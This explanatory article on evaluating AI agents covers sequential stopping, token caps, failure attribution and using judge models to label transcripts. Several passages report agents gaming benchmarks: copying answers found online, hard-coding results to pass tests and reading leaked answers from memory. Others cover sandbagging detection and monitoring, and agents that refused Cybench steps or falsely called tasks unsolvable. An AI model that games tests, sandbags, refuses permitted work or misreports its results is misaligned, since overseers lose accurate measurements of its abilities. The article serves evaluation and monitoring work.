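Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good agents on up to 100 tasks, checking the results after every 20 and declaring a winner as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. Each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm across the five checks is about 14%, nearly three times the error rate the evaluator would report. The chance would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) if the checks were independent, but they share much of their data, so false alarms tend to coincide.

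Checking results more often makes false positives more likely. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated a leaderboard on which evaluators watched an ordinary confidence interval continuously and stopped at the first favourable result. 61% of the time, the evaluators declared a difference that didn't exist.

With five planned checks, the evaluator can require significance at the 1% level each time, which keeps the total chance of a false positive below 5%. A test based on betting allows any number of checks, and *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) applies it to language models. A simple version for two agents works like this.

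To test whether agent A is better than agent B, an evaluator starts with an imaginary $1. Both agents attempt the same tasks in random order. Before each task, the evaluator bets half the money on A. The money grows by half if only A solves the task, falls by half if only B does, and otherwise stays the same.

If the agents are equally good, A and B are equally likely to win, so each bet multiplies the money by (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 on average. If more than 5% of evaluators reached $20 and stopped there, the average across all evaluators would be above $1, which is impossible because the bets don't change the average. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks the results. This is a case of Ville's inequality, from 1939.

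| Tasks attempted | Solved only by A | Solved only by B | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | $1.69 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | $3.80 |
| 30 | 7 | 2 | $4.27 |
| 40 | 9 | 2 | $9.61 |
| 47 | 11 | 2 | $21.62 |

In this example, the evaluator can stop after 47 tasks and conclude that A is better, which saves 53 runs of each agent. The evaluator must choose the size of each bet before seeing the result, and repeated runs of one task can't count as separate bets.

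The saving depends on how much the agents differ. If A wins 90% of the tasks on which the results differ, the test needs about 11 such tasks on average. If A wins 75%, it needs about 24. An ordinary test with the number fixed in advance at 23 would detect that advantage 80% of the time, so being able to check the results at any time saves little or nothing here.

Stopping early also exaggerates the lead. After 47 tasks, A is 19 points ahead, but the evaluator stopped just after a good stretch for A. The test shows which agent is better, but an evaluator who also needs to know by how much should run more tasks or use a confidence interval that stays valid when results are checked repeatedly.

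Several recent studies apply sequential tests to agents. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses one to check whether an update has made an agent worse. The test compares two possible success rates, for example the original 90% and a lower 80%. A failure is twice as likely at the lower rate, so each failure doubles the evidence for a drop, while each success multiplies it by 8/9. The evaluator stops when the evidence is strong enough either way, and so can also conclude that nothing has changed. Bhardwaj reports that this took 78% fewer runs than using a fixed number. The study's 7,605 runs cost $227 in total, about three cents each, so the tasks were far smaller than those in most agent benchmarks.

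Li and colleagues compared 15 poker agents over 71,439 hands. The main saving they report is a factor of 74, which comes mainly from correcting the results for luck to make them much less noisy. This figure also relies on an interval that is only approximately valid. With an exactly valid interval, the factor was 1.37.

An evaluator who wants to estimate a score rather than pick a winner can stop when the confidence interval is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a free program from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that applies this rule. In nine tests, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs and changed scores by an average of 0.6 points out of 100. Those tests used exam questions and writing exercises, not agents, and the original plan was generous, with ten repeats of about 200 items. An agent evaluation with one or two runs per task has far fewer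 runs to cut.

Stopping early is riskier when successes are rare. An agent with a 1% success rate has a 55% chance of failing all of its first 60 attempts, and an evaluator who stops there may conclude that it can't do the task. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop delays stopping by treating the interval as five times its actual width.

Stopping repeats early can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, lets evaluators skip further repeats of a task once its results are consistent, as AISI's *Early Stopping* explains. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time will pass the first two runs 64% of the time. An evaluator who stopped there and marked the task as reliably solved would be wrong, because the agent has only a 17% chance of passing eight runs in a row.

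### Capping the tokens

A token cap is the simplest way to save money, and many evaluators use one without considering it a shortcut, but it can substantially affect the result. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. Agents solved around 8% of AISI's own hacking tasks only after the cap reached 10 million tokens or more.

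A token cap affects long tasks most. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a skilled person. Tasks that take a person an hour needed millions of tokens, and a week-long task would need billions. In a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

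Newer models also gain more from a higher token limit. When AISI raised the limit on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the best recent models' time horizon at an 80% success rate rose from about two hours to 14. Progress over the past year looked about 60% faster at the higher limit, a difference that would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. The limit therefore matters even to forecasters who care only about the trend.

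Rankings can change too. Suppose two agents get these scores:

| | Cap of 1 million tokens | Cap of 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 50% | 55% |
| Newer agent | 45% | 70% |

The older agent looks better with the low cap. Both columns are correct, but the left one measures the share of tasks an agent solves with a million tokens. That is the right figure for a company that will impose the same limit, but not for a government that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do. Running more tasks or repeats at the low cap would only make the left column more precise.

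A low token cap can still be a reasonable choice if the evaluator states it. AISI has kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens when estimating time horizons on short hacking tasks, because without it models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the resulting figures understate what the models can do.

### Reporting a curve instead of a score

AISI's remedy is to report performance at every token budget up to a high limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind much of AISI's work on this, gave every run a large budget and recorded the number of tokens at which each run first succeeded. The score at any smaller budget is the share of runs that had succeeded within that budget, so there is no need for a separate evaluation at each one.

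Suppose an agent is run five times. Four runs succeed, after 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 8 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The score is then 40% with a cap of 1 million tokens, 60% with a cap of 5 million and 80% with a cap of 10 million. Scores at smaller caps can be calculated this way only if a smaller cap wouldn't have changed how the agent behaved before reaching it. An agent that knows it has little time left may take a different approach.

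The evaluator can then check whether the curve is still rising at the end. McFadyen and colleagues use

growth = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

which gives the number of points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. If an agent scores 57% with 5 million tokens and 60% with 10 million, the growth is 3/0.301, or about 10 points. They count anything below one point as a plateau. By that standard, all six models they tested on Terminal-Bench were still improving at 10 million tokens, so their final scores are lower bounds.

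These curves describe what an agent can achieve under favourable conditions. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted a run as successful if any of them was correct. In half the runs on the main benchmarks, they also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, resubmitting answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The curves also can't fall when an agent replaces a right answer with a wrong one. To measure how an agent performs in ordinary use, an evaluator should grade only its final answer at each budget.

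Token prices vary a lot between models, so tokens aren't always the best unit for the horizontal axis. A July 2026 note by METR mostly uses money instead, which also allows a curve for people on the same chart.

A curve costs more than a capped score because every failed run uses the whole budget, and AISI is still working on ways to predict scores at large budgets from runs with smaller ones. But the curve shows where a cap would barely change the score. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points, so an evaluator could have kept the lower limit. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones generally kept improving, so a cap that barely affects one generation of models may be too low for the next.

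## What it means to explain a failed run

A run that hits its token cap gets the same grade as one in which the agent could not work out what to do. Failure analysis means reading transcripts to find out why runs failed and counting the causes. Evaluators need it to interpret a score, because some failures result from problems with the test rather than the agent's lack of ability.

### What a failure can mean

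The table shows six ways to fail the password task, in which the agent has to stop people logging in with an empty password.

| Cause | Example | What it means for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability | The agent repairs the form but doesn't realise that the server has the same hole | The failure counts, as it should |
| Broken environment | The website crashes whatever the agent does | Too low as a measure of ability |
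| Faulty grader | The website now refuses empty passwords, but the test script expects a different error message | Too low as a measure of ability |
| Unclear instructions | The grader also tests an old login page that the instructions never mention | Partly measures how well the agent guesses what the author wanted |
| Refusal | The agent suspects an attempted break-in and declines to help | Right for ordinary use, too low as an upper bound on ability |
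| Exhausted budget | The agent finds the faulty check just as its tokens run out | Valid only for that budget |

Whether a failed run should count against an agent depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company choosing an agent should count refusals as failures, because a refused job doesn't get done. A government that wants to know whether a model could help a hacker should not take a refusal to mean that the model can't, since a determined user may find a way around the refusal.

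Sometimes a score alone is reason to suspect a bad task. According to Anthropic's guide, when a leading model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task is usually broken. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for agents that keep failing easy tasks, which may be impossible as written, and for agents that succeed only on hard tasks, which may contain a shortcut. Someone has to look at the task and the transcripts to confirm either suspicion.

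Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent encountered at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. On two of the benchmarks, AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent violated an explicit instruction in its final answer in over 60% of failed tasks.

The search found obstacles from broken environments in 40% of the failed runs, but it did not establish whether the agents would have succeeded without them. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent solved the task. Evaluators therefore also need to know how often obstacles occur in successful runs. If obstacles had also occurred in 35% of successful runs, they would explain few of the failures.

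Some of the instruction violations were also the evaluators' fault, although a reader who saw only the benchmark's instructions would blame the agent. AssistantBench's instructions require a blank answer when an agent can't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions required an answer marked as false. Some agents therefore submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, and the grader counted it as wrong.

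Failures with the same grade can also do very different amounts of harm. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked a flight with the wrong credit card, a failure that gets the same score of zero as giving no answer. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent would want a separate label for harm.

### Successes that should not count

An agent can also pass without the ability the task is meant to test. In eight cases on AssistantBench, agents found the benchmark's answers online, either in the published dataset or in a research paper. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar problem in KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors. The benchmark left the correct results in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

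The do-nothing agent could pass τ-bench tasks because Yao and colleagues' grader compares the final database with the correct one, and an untouched database sometimes matches. Anyone who opened the transcripts would see at once that the agent had done nothing, which is not obvious from its score of 38% on the airline tasks.

A few false successes can change the order at the top of a ranking, where scores are close. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which incorrect repairs passed the tests on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Because the tests were incomplete, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

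Sometimes the agent finds a valid solution that the task's author didn't expect. Anthropic's guide reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Anthropic regards this as a creative solution that the grader was too narrow to accept, but an airline might call it an exploit. The transcript shows what the agent did, but the evaluator has to decide whose interests define success before labelling the run.

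Evaluators should read successful runs as well as failed ones, because reading only the failures biases the corrected score upwards. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs, and an evaluator finds that the environment was broken in eight of the 40 failed runs. Dropping those eight raises the score from 60% to 65% (60/92). If the evaluator then finds that the agent copied the answer in three of the successful runs, and counts those as failures, the score falls to 62% (57/92).

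Dropping runs spoiled by environment crashes can bias the result. Longer runs are more likely to hit a crash and are often attempts at hard tasks, so the remaining runs may cover easier tasks than the original set. Repairing the environment and rerunning the affected tasks costs more but avoids this bias.

### Three mistakes in one run

Even when the environment and grader are sound enough, a failed run often contains several mistakes. Suppose an agent attempts the password task and the transcript shows the following:

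- At step 3, the agent reads the code of the login form and assumes that only the form checks passwords. The server checks them too, and its check also lets empty passwords through.
- At step 8, it searches the server code for the word "password". The search tool times out and returns an empty list, which the agent takes to mean that there were no matches.
- At step 17, after repairing the form, it runs the website's tests. One fails because the server still accepts an empty password. The agent decides that the test is out of date and stops.

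The grader then sends an empty password straight to the server, gets in and fails the run.

If "the cause" means the first error, it is the wrong assumption at step 3. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for finding critical failures in long runs, uses a rule like this. Its instructions are to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates, and to choose the original mistake when later steps only repeat or amplify it.

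If the cause of a failure means the last avoidable error, the cause here is the agent's decision at step 17, when it could still have repaired the server. This definition suits someone who wants to add a final check to catch failures before they do damage.

A third definition is the step whose correction would have led to success. The evaluator can't identify this step just by reading the transcript, because nobody knows what the agent would have done after the correction. The evaluator has to restore the environment to its state just before the step, correct the step and let the agent continue. The evaluator could, for example, do this ten times for each mistake, and also ten times with the original step unchanged.

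| Step | Correction | Passes after correction | Passes with original step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The agent notes that the server may check passwords too | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 8 | The search returns the server's password check | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 17 | The agent investigates the failed test | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Correcting step 8 helps most, so the search tool is to blame under the third definition. The wrong assumption mattered little, because in most continuations from step 3 the search works and the agent discovers its mistake by itself.

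The three definitions therefore give three different steps. The cause is the agent under the first two and the environment under the third. If many runs looked like this one, an evaluator could attribute nearly all failures to the agent or nearly all to the environment, depending only on the definition, so the report has to state which definition the readers used.

### Testing a cause with new runs

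The last column of the table shows that most of the agent's eight passes after step 3 was corrected would have happened anyway. Without that column, correcting step 3 would seem almost as effective as correcting step 8, after which the agent passes nine times.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds this comparison into a benchmark. Its agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and cancelling orders. When a run fails, a model proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, takes the new action and lets the original agent continue from there, five times in total. It then does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

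When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step with the agent's original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. They kept only failures the agent tended to repeat, so the rate could be higher for ordinary failures. An evaluator who corrected a step, saw the run succeed and stopped there would often credit a correction that did nothing.

One example shows how much plausible explanations of a failure can differ. An agent had to pay a customer compensation for late deliveries and failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Replacing the email at step 43 usually led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five when the software repeated the original email. Making the agent look up a particular order at step 34 led to three successes in five, compared with none. Changing the amount of a refund at step 42 made things worse, with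 no successes compared with three when the agent was left alone.

Five continuations are too few to be sure about the middle case. If looking up the order had made no difference, all three successes would still have fallen on that side about one time in 12. The ten continuations in the password example are also too few. If the success rates in the table were correct, the evaluator would need about 100 continuations of each kind for an 80% chance of showing that step 8 mattered more than step 17.

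*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with chance recoveries differently, by having the agent decide again at each step in turn and finding the latest step at which this still changes the result, called the point of commitment. Choosing the step with the largest effect would be misleading, because an agent that repeats an early step also gets a new chance at every later one. The point of commitment is in effect a tested version of the last avoidable error. The placebo in *ReplayRCA* removes the same distortion but doesn't favour late steps, so the two methods can attribute the same failure to different steps.

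A run may fail only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either one prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible and the blame adds up to 200%. Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The evaluator imagines correcting the steps one at a time, credits each step with the improvement it adds, and averages over all possible orders. Whichever of the two steps is corrected first gets all the credit, so each ends up with half. In an artificial example with a known answer, Shah's program gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a harmless third step about zero.

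All these tests are expensive because changing one step means running every later step again (*CausalFlow*, 2026). The small test in the password example takes 60 continuations. If each covers half a run on average, explaining a single failure costs about $60 on the ten-minute tasks in the worked example and $12,000 on the 32-hour tasks. The tests also require an environment that the evaluator can restore exactly, which rules out live websites and emails to real people. For most failures, evaluators will have to rely on reading. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls a cause inferred this way an untested hypothesis.

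### Failures with no decisive step

Some runs fail because of something the agent never did. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs on τ-bench. They looked for the first database change that made the correct final state unreachable, and found one in only 66 runs (11%). The share was nearly 40% for airline tasks but about 2% for retail tasks. In most of the other runs, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while it could still have solved the problem.

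This definition of a decisive step is strict. In the password example, none of the three mistakes would qualify, because the agent could have repaired the server at any time before it stopped. The failures outside the 11% therefore have no point of no return, but they may still have an explanation.

Annotators who must name a step even when none fits well usually choose the point where the agent gave up. In the label sets that Naagarajan and Streif examined, always naming the last step, without reading the run, matches the label 67% to 96% of the time. For such runs, a label like "stopped too early" describes the failure better than a step number.

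### Building a set of labels by hand

Evaluators usually start without a list of failure labels, so two or more people read a small batch of transcripts and describe in their own words what went wrong. They group similar descriptions and give each group a name, a definition and an example. Then they label a second batch separately, compare results, and rewrite any definition they interpreted differently. They repeat this with new batches until they agree well enough to divide the remaining transcripts between them.

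The final check should be on a batch of runs that wasn't used in the rewriting. Otherwise the annotators may agree only because they have already discussed those runs.

Two annotators deciding whether the agent or the test was at fault in each failed run can often agree by chance, so the share of runs on which they agree is a poor measure of success.

| | B blames the agent | B blames the test | Total |
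|---|---|---|---|
| A blames the agent | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A blames the test | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 runs. But each blames the agent 80% of the time, so even if they labelled runs at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

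A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each annotator had blamed the agent in half the runs, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. Kappas from datasets with different mixes of failures are therefore hard to compare.

The table also shows that annotators can report the same totals and still disagree about individual runs. Both would report that the test was at fault in 20% of failures, but they agreed on only ten of the 30 runs in which at least one of them blamed the test. A developer who wanted to repair the faulty tests would get a very different list from each annotator.

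Kappa measures how consistently annotators label runs, so a high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct. Two annotators who follow a rule of always naming the last step will agree every time and learn nothing about why the agent failed. Strict rules make labels more precise, in the sense used earlier for scores, but not necessarily more valid.

### How well experts agree

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues built MAST, a widely used set of labels for failures in systems where several agents work together. Expert annotators studied 150 transcripts and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents that misunderstand or ignore one another, and inadequate checking of the result. They revised the definitions over several rounds of labelling, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88.

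That agreement is high, but it is between people who had helped to settle the definitions, so a newcomer with only the written guide would probably agree with them less. The labels also apply to a whole run, so two annotators can agree that the agents failed to check their result without agreeing on when they should have checked it.

Experts can agree much less on other labels. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of the downsides of coordination in groups of agents, experts judged several possible stages of failure. On whether the agents had grounded their exchange in shared facts, one of these stages, the experts reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of only 0.398.

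Naming the exact step is even harder. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They call an error decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later actions to match, would turn the failure into a success. If a run has several decisive errors, they label the earliest. This definition combines the third meaning of "cause" with the first, but the annotators applied it by reading the runs and didn't run the agents again.

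Three experts labelled the runs in three rounds. They first divided the runs equally. Each expert named the agent at fault, the step and the reason, and marked any uncertain labels. They then discussed the uncertain labels until everyone was persuaded, without simply following the majority. Finally, each expert checked another's labels. The work took 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per run in total.

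The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they disagreed on some of these before the discussion. Since only one expert labelled each run at first, the study can't provide a kappa for all 184 runs. The experts agreed on one label for every run after discussion, but this doesn't show that another group would have chosen the same labels.

Ma and colleagues later reviewed 29 of these runs and considered the labels uncertain in 14. In nine, the agents had tried several strategies, each with its own mistake. In five, it was unclear which of two agents was at fault, for example when one gave an impossible instruction and the other clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems. Ma and colleagues were arguing for testing causes with new runs, so they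 had a motive to look for weak labels, but their detailed explanations make the criticism credible.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurement of this disagreement. Three experts, each with at least five years of experience in AI, independently read all 289 failed runs and could mark as many steps as they liked. This took about 346 hours. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, 27.8% by two and 56.1% by just one. If one expert marked a step, another had only about a 48% chance of marking it too.

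The experts disagreed partly because their instructions deliberately left out what a correct approach would look like. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with writing code first. Stricter instructions would have raised agreement, but only by requiring everyone to use one of these views.

In and colleagues keep the disagreement among their three experts and rank the steps by how many experts blamed each one. A developer can start with the steps that all three blamed. An evaluator measuring how common each type of failure is can similarly record every type that occurs in a run instead of making readers choose one. The shares will then add up to more than 100%, and the report should describe them as how often each problem occurred, not how many failures it caused.

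## Having models read the transcripts

Many evaluations produce far more text than people can practically read. A case study from AISI, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, covers 6,390 runs, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. Evaluators therefore often have a judge model read the transcripts and label what happened.

Having models read the transcripts costs far less than paying people to do it. The runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, according to Kapoor and colleagues. At GPT-5's September 2025 price, having a judge model read all of that text once would cost about $3,100, excluding the judge's answers. The actual cost would probably be lower, because successive calls repeat much of the same text. Paying people to read the same runs would cost roughly $815,000.

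The accuracy lost by using a judge model depends on the task. Judge models are fairly good at spotting a behaviour the evaluator has described, less reliable at choosing between failure labels, and worst at locating the step that decided a run's outcome.

### From transcript to label

Two tools automate much of this work: Docent, from the research lab Transluce, and Inspect Scout, which AISI built with the software developer Meridian Labs. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often agents ignore a failed test, as the agent did in the password task. The work has six steps:

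1. Split long transcripts into pieces, or keep only the relevant messages, such as test results and the actions that follow them.
2. Ask the judge model a precise question. "Did the agent make a mistake?" is too vague. "Did a test fail after the last code change, and did the agent then stop without investigating?" is better.
3. Require an explanation before the answer, with the numbers of the messages that support it.
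4. Group the positive answers by cause. Some agents may have called the test out of date, while others never read its output.
5. Have a person label a sample of runs without seeing the judge model's answers. The sample should include runs that the judge model didn't flag.
6. Revise the question wherever the two sets of labels differ, and repeat.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* notes that judge models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript, and that requiring them to cite line numbers makes these errors rarer and easier to catch. It also notes that some judge models start working on the agent's task instead of labelling the run, so the instructions should mark clearly where the transcript begins and ends.

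Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes how Docent has a model answer a question about each transcript separately and then groups the answers, for example sorting failed attempts to open a file by root cause. Scout can search transcripts for fixed patterns or have a model answer questions about them, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lists checking the results against human labels among its features. NIST's own tool for finding cheating gives several reviewer models the intended solution along with the transcript. Each model returns a confidence from 1 to 10, and NIST reports the cases with an average of at least 5.

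The worked example in *Seven simple steps* shows why the last two steps matter. Agents had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and in some transcripts they refused to continue because a step was "too dangerous". The researchers first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed clear refusals that were worded differently. They then had a judge model sort each run into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. It chose the right category for 99.0% of 400 samples.

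Until they reviewed those results, the researchers had not noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable. They then added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the judge model again. The 99.0% shows that the judge model could apply the first definition, but that definition was incomplete.

### Spotting a named behaviour

Kapoor and colleagues used Docent to look for six kinds of behaviour, including violated instructions, obstacles in the environment and cheating. They refined each question until it was close to a decision tree, then had GPT-5 read 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks.

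People checked a sample of the runs that GPT-5 had flagged, looking at one behaviour on each of three benchmarks. GPT-5 was correct on 87% of 49 runs flagged for violated instructions on AssistantBench, 94% of 36 runs flagged for the same behaviour on τ-bench, and all 31 runs flagged for agents checking their own work on CORE-Bench. At 15 minutes per run, having people check these 116 runs would cost about $4,350, more than having a model read all the leaderboard's transcripts once.

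These figures measure precision, the share of flags that are correct, but not recall, the share of real cases that the judge model finds. A judge model could have the same precision and still miss half of all violations. To measure recall, somebody has to read runs without flags, and Kapoor and colleagues decided against this because the transcripts were so long and complex.

None of the three checks covered obstacles in the environment. GPT-5 flagged such obstacles more often in failed runs than in successful ones, but the gap varied a lot between benchmarks.

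| Benchmark | Obstacle flagged in failed runs | Obstacle flagged in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| SciCode | 43.8% | 28.0% |
| CORE-Bench | 40.3% | 10.6% |

The gap on AssistantBench is weaker evidence that obstacles cause failure than it looks, because the judge model was told to flag an obstacle only if the run ended without a final answer, and a run without an answer can hardly succeed. On SciCode, the judge model was supposed to flag only impassable obstacles, yet it flagged them in 28% of runs that solved at least part of the task. The CORE-Bench figures are easier to interpret, and they suggest that obstacles account for some failures there.

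METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) allows a better test because it includes runs that people have confirmed as harmless. METR used it to measure how well judge models detect cheating and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). When the threshold was set so that 5% of harmless runs were falsely flagged, the best judge models caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs.

When a behaviour is rare, most of a judge model's flags can be wrong even if the model is fairly accurate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and a judge model catches 85% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless runs. It flags 17 runs with cheating and 49 without, so only about a quarter of its flags are correct. The judge model is still useful, because a person has to read 66 transcripts instead of 1,000.

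The true catch rate may be lower than 80% to 90%. METR found its natural examples of cheating through odd scores, keyword searches and automatic classification, so the dataset excludes subtle cases that none of these methods caught. Most of its sandbagging examples came from models that METR had instructed to underperform, and METR warns that these are often obvious.

METR had already used this kind of monitoring in its review of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The cheating results are easier to trust because a person can open a flagged run and see the cheating. The conclusion about underperformance depends on how much deliberate underperformance the review would have missed. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers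 to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading.

### Choosing a failure label

For the same judge model, choosing among several labels is harder than answering yes or no. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) tested a judge model on agents that answer questions from stored memories. The judge agreed with people on whether an answer was correct in 92% of 200 cases. It agreed with them on why an answer was wrong in 85% of cases, with only three labels to choose from. It mostly confused failing to find the right memory with failing to use it.

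Longer lists of labels became common after Cemri and colleagues released MAST in 2025. They used a judge model to tag a larger collection of transcripts with their labels, more than 1,600 according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). The high kappa reported for MAST measures agreement between people, not the accuracy of the automatic labels.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a harder test, with 18 labels and 182 failed runs from many benchmarks. Two panels of three people labelled the runs separately, and agreement between the panels had a kappa of 0.66. The judge model's agreement with the panels' combined labels was lower, at 0.51. It would probably do slightly worse on new runs, because the researchers chose its instructions using the same 182.

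Small changes to the instructions had large effects. For runs that ended because the agent ran out of time, the ordinary definition gave a kappa of 0.48. When the researchers added a detailed instruction to rank this label above others, the judge model never chose the label, and kappa fell to zero. An evaluator who looked only at the average over all labels could easily miss this.

Other studies report higher agreement. In *The Collaboration Tax*, the judge model's kappa against the majority vote of four experts ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 across four stages of failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports 0.81 between a model and a person on failures documented on GitHub, where programmers share code and report problems. Agreement between that person and a second was only 0.65 on a sample of 150 such failures. The samples differ, so this doesn't prove that the model is better than a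 second person. Written reports may also explain what went wrong, which would make them easier to label than raw transcripts.

A label can be nearly useless even when judges usually agree on it. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two judge models agreed in 80% of 360 runs on whether wrong reasoning had driven a decision. They would have agreed about 76% of the time by choosing at random in the same proportions, so their kappa was only 0.17. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for judging whether an agent had reached intermediate goals, but it counted every case that people found ambiguous as agreement with the judge model.

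Labels work best when they describe something recorded during the run. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found that failures were easier to label from evidence such as a code file that contradicted the agent's report than by assessing the agent's thinking. Evaluators can often rewrite labels that require a guess about the agent. For example, they can replace "the agent was overconfident" with "the agent reported success after a failed test", which can be checked against two messages.

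### Locating the decisive step

In 2025, Who&When showed that automatic methods did this job badly. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent at fault and 14.2% for naming the step (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). Some methods did worse than guessing. Naming the agent is easier because one agent may act many times in a run, so a judge model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026).

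The methods' true accuracy was probably somewhat higher than 14.2%, because the human labels are disputed. A successor, Who&When Pro, avoids such disputes by creating failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro's builders inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, which gave them 12,326 failed runs.

But inserted errors can leave clues to their location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined a part of Who&When Pro in which an agent plays text games, and found that the agent's reasoning stops after the inserted error. Always choosing the last step that contains reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. A judge model could therefore get a nearly perfect score without understanding the failure. The paper recommends also measuring accuracy on the runs where such a simple rule gives the wrong answer.

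Canale and Soulis avoid the need for labels by testing whether a judge model's correction works. They gave 13 current models 62 failed runs from their simulated online shop and asked each model to choose one step to change in each run and supply a replacement action. With corrections from the best model, Grok 4.7, the original agent succeeded 55.8% of the time, compared with about 4.5% when it repeated its own action at the same step. For five of the 62 runs, no model's correction ever worked.

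This is far better than 14.2%, but the two figures measure different things. Several corrections may fix the same run, while only one step counts as correct in Who&When. The failed runs also came from small models and averaged about 14,000 tokens, but a single agent transcript can have hundreds of thousands, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*.

The choice of judge model matters less than the ranking suggests, since none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But models often diagnosed the same run differently. Two models named the same step 62% of the time on average, and even GPT-6 Luna, asked twice about the same runs, named the same step only 74% of the time.

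An evaluator might ask several models which step to correct and choose the most common answer. Corrections at the step that most of the other models chose produced an average gain of 48.1 percentage points, compared with 30.5 at other steps. But agreeing with the majority doesn't guarantee that a model is right. GPT-6 Astra chose the majority's step in 87% of runs, more often than any other model, but came eighth in repairing them.

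### What judge models miss

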